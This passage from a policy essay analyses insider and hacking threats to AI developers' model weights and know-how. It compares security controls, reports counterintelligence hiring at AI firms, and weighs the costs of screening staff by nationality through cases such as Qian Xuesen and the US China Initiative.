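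Real sponsors fall in between, because switching takes time and adds risk. A capable state that wants a file of weights is probably close to the first situation. Employees who take customer lists to their next job are close to the second. The model treats all thefts as equally harmful. It also leaves out combined operations, in which an insider such as Tian Xi at Safran may raise the hackers' chances above either figure in the table.

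### Controls that work on both routes

So far each unit of spending has worked against only one route. Suppose the defender can also buy a shared control, each unit of which counts as three-quarters of a unit against both insiders and intrusion. Spending eight units on it and two on insiders alone brings the chance for each route down to 0.05, half the level achieved by the best separate spending. In this model, a shared control is the better purchase whenever it is more than half as effective on each route as a specialised one. The table compares five common controls.

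| Control | Against insiders | Against intruders | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Keeps out some planted or compromised applicants | Almost nothing | People change after they are hired |
| Two-person approval | Stops one person acting alone | Stops someone with a single stolen account | Two people may conspire, or the second may approve without looking |
| Compartmentalisation | Limits what each person can reveal | Limits what each stolen account can reach | Slows work that combines several fields |
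| Fewer copies | Fewer people can reach the file | Fewer computers need guarding | Does little for what people remember |
| Limits on outgoing data | Slow down the copying of large files | Do the same | Don't stop short secrets or a storage device in a pocket |

Of these measures, only vetting is used almost entirely against insiders, and Bunn and Sagan devote a lesson to its limits. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, passed lie detector tests. Leonid Smirnov had worked at his institute for many years before he stole uranium from it. Schouten concludes that periodic checks and continued monitoring matter even more than the first screening, because people who develop a motive over time seem to be more common than those who arrive with one.

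Checking applicants' identities is still worthwhile for a developer that attracts impostors. Anthropic told investors that people seeking jobs under false identities had already targeted it, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026).

In 2004, the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland required two managers to open its vault together, so thieves took both managers' families hostage and left with £26 million. No check on the managers' loyalty would have helped. The two-person rule did make the crime harder, because the thieves had to control two households at once. Such a rule can similarly force a hacker to compromise a second account on a separate device, but only if the approver reads the request.

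Compartments, fewer copies and limits on outgoing data are the clearest controls against both insiders and outsiders, because they restrict what anyone can take, whatever their motive or location. Fewer copies and outgoing limits are probably the best value for protecting model weights, while know-how has to be protected mainly by compartments. Compartments can also hide warning signs, as Hasan's case shows, so a company that divides up its research should still collect reports of worrying behaviour in one place.

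OpenAI has reportedly adopted several of these controls. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* describes restricted access to sensitive projects, proprietary technology kept on offline systems, fingerprint scans at office doors, and a rule that blocks external connections unless someone approves them. The changes came after DeepSeek released a model that it had reportedly trained by distillation, which none of these controls would stop.

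### The hiring of counterintelligence staff

AI developers have recently begun to hire people who used to catch spies. Ma reports figures that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs, a company that tracks hiring. Anthropic hired nine people for counterintelligence work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 by mid-November 2026. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. Most of these jobs pay between $200,000 and $500,000.

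The figures may be less exact than they look. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese article based on the same data, appears to treat them as posts being recruited for rather than people hired. Either way, the increase is large but the teams are small.

Job advertisements show more clearly what the companies want. According to Huxiu, in early 2024 OpenAI was looking for an insider risk investigator with at least three years' experience, with pay of up to $275,000. Its recent advertisement for a senior investigator asks for eight years' experience and an American security clearance, and offers up to $500,000 plus shares. The senior investigator would track threats from employees, outside attackers and suppliers, and check hardware and software from vendors.

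At Anthropic, a threat intelligence engineer tracks groups that attack AI companies and searches the company's systems for signs of them. A separate internal risk investigator looks into technical alerts about staff and outside threats against them, and sometimes conducts sensitive interviews.

The companies have recruited senior officials too. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in 2024. In August 2025 it hired Aristedes Mahairas, who had spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, to run its corporate security. Constantin, citing the Financial Times, says OpenAI has also hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces". Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building closed to other staff, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

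This evidence doesn't show that the companies now put insiders first. The counts leave out most of the engineers who defend their networks, and some of the new staff watch for hackers. The hiring is consistent with a sponsor who uses both routes, but also with the simpler explanation that these companies had almost no counterintelligence staff and are catching up. In 2024 John Carlin, a former Justice Department official, told Axios that some smaller technology companies he had advised hadn't thought about the problem at all.

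### Slower research and lost trust

Strict controls slow research, which worries companies that fear falling behind. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" while competition is so intense. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs.

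Investigations can also damage trust. Huxiu reports that OpenAI dismissed three researchers on 1 October 2026 after its security team, investigating a leak, examined their private phones and found that they had exchanged disappearing messages with an outside researcher. The three denied leaking anything and wrote that the sudden dismissals were destroying the company's open culture. OpenAI replied that they had broken clear rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but employees who come to see the security team as a threat may stop reporting colleagues or strangers who worry them, and the team depends on those reports.

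The loss of talent could do more harm than either. According to Mint, China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many foreign nationals. Several Trump administration officials have called employing Chinese nationals a security weakness. Jacob Coxon, who worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic before resigning in September 2026, wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI* reports that he was "90% sure" both companies had Chinese spies, which remains unproven.

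### Qian Xuesen

The United States lost a leading rocket scientist through this kind of suspicion. Qian Xuesen came from China in 1935 and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. In 1945 the American military sent him to Germany to question captured rocket engineers. In 1950, a few months after Klaus Fuchs confessed, the government withdrew Qian's security clearance because it believed he had belonged to the Communist Party in the 1930s, which he denied.

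When Qian tried to leave for China, US officials detained him and seized his papers. The government ordered his deportation but kept him in the country for five years, partly so that his knowledge would go out of date. He left in 1955, after negotiations between the two governments, and became the leading figure in China's missile and space programmes. Dan Kimball, a former Secretary of the Navy who had known him, called forcing him out the stupidest thing the United States had ever done.

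Officials in 1950 had some reason to be careful, because Fuchs had passed his vetting and he too had been a communist. In 1999 a congressional committee went further and presumed that Qian had been a spy, but it published no proof. China also received missiles and advisers from the Soviet Union, so its programme did not depend on Qian alone.

Expelling Qian was probably a greater mistake than withdrawing his clearance. Withdrawing it cut him off from new secrets, and the government could have restored it later. Expelling him gave China his experience and his ability to train others, and the five-year delay did little to reduce the value of either. Even if he had been passing on documents, China gained far more from having him in person.

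### The China Initiative

The US Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to prosecute economic espionage and trade secret theft linked to China. On the same day, it announced the charges over Micron's memory chips. Prosecutors later brought many cases that instead accused academics of failing to disclose links with Chinese institutions when they applied for grants.

Several China Initiative cases ended without convictions. A judge acquitted Anming Hu, an engineer at the University of Tennessee, in 2021, and prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen, a professor at MIT, in January 2022. MIT Technology Review counted 77 cases under the Initiative and found that only about a quarter included charges under the Economic Espionage Act, the main law against stealing trade secrets. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage.

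The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who ran its national security division, said he had found no evidence that bias had driven the prosecutions. But he accepted that grouping the cases under one country's name had given the harmful impression that the department treated people with links to China differently. The share of Chinese defendants alone cannot settle whether prosecutors were biased, because they were looking for people who helped the Chinese state, which recruits many of its own citizens. The cases also can't show whom prosecutors would have found if they had looked elsewhere.

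The Initiative may also have driven scientists away. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese origin at American universities, published in 2023, 61% said they had thought about leaving the country. People who felt threatened may have been more likely to answer, and many who think about leaving may never go. Still, a policy meant to keep know-how in the United States could send some of it to China, as happened with Qian.

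### The defence of screening by nationality

Defenders of screening by nationality have a serious argument, which is that a government has more hold over its own citizens than over other people. It can threaten their relatives at home or offer them a career there. CSIS found that Chinese nationality helps predict espionage, although Chinese descent does not. Governments also limit many secret jobs to their own citizens, and few people object.

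One of Bunn and Sagan's cases supports the defenders. In 1984, after the Indian army attacked Sikh separatists in the Golden Temple at Amritsar, officials suggested moving Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's Sikh bodyguards to the outer perimeter of her compound. She refused because removing the Sikhs from her house would have damaged her reputation as a secular leader. Two of the guards killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan conclude that leaders should not overrule security professionals for purely personal or political reasons.

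That proposal was narrower than a hiring ban. It concerned a handful of armed men during a crisis, and they would have kept their jobs. A rule for a whole company affects far more innocent people. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 1,000 are citizens of a rival state. Four of those 1,000 are spies, and so is one of the other 4,000. The rival state's citizens are then sixteen times as likely as their colleagues to be spies, but excluding them all would remove 996 honest people along with the four spies and leave the fifth spy in place.

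The rival's intelligence service could also recruit people who aren't its own citizens, as Chinese officials have done with Americans. It has more reason to do so if it can no longer place its own citizens. Screening by nationality therefore has the same weakness as spending the whole budget on one route, because the rival can switch to another.

Nationality is not a safe reason to trust someone. When Bunn and Sagan's paper appeared, Japan did not require background checks for sensitive jobs at its nuclear plants, partly because some officials believed that Japanese people were loyal by nature. Sagan called this belief wishful thinking, given that a Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, had released sarin on the Tokyo subway.

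A developer can instead base its checks on the job. Everyone who can copy the weights would go through the same financial review and need the same second approval, wherever they were born. This costs more than checking only foreigners, which gives the company another reason to limit how many people have that access.
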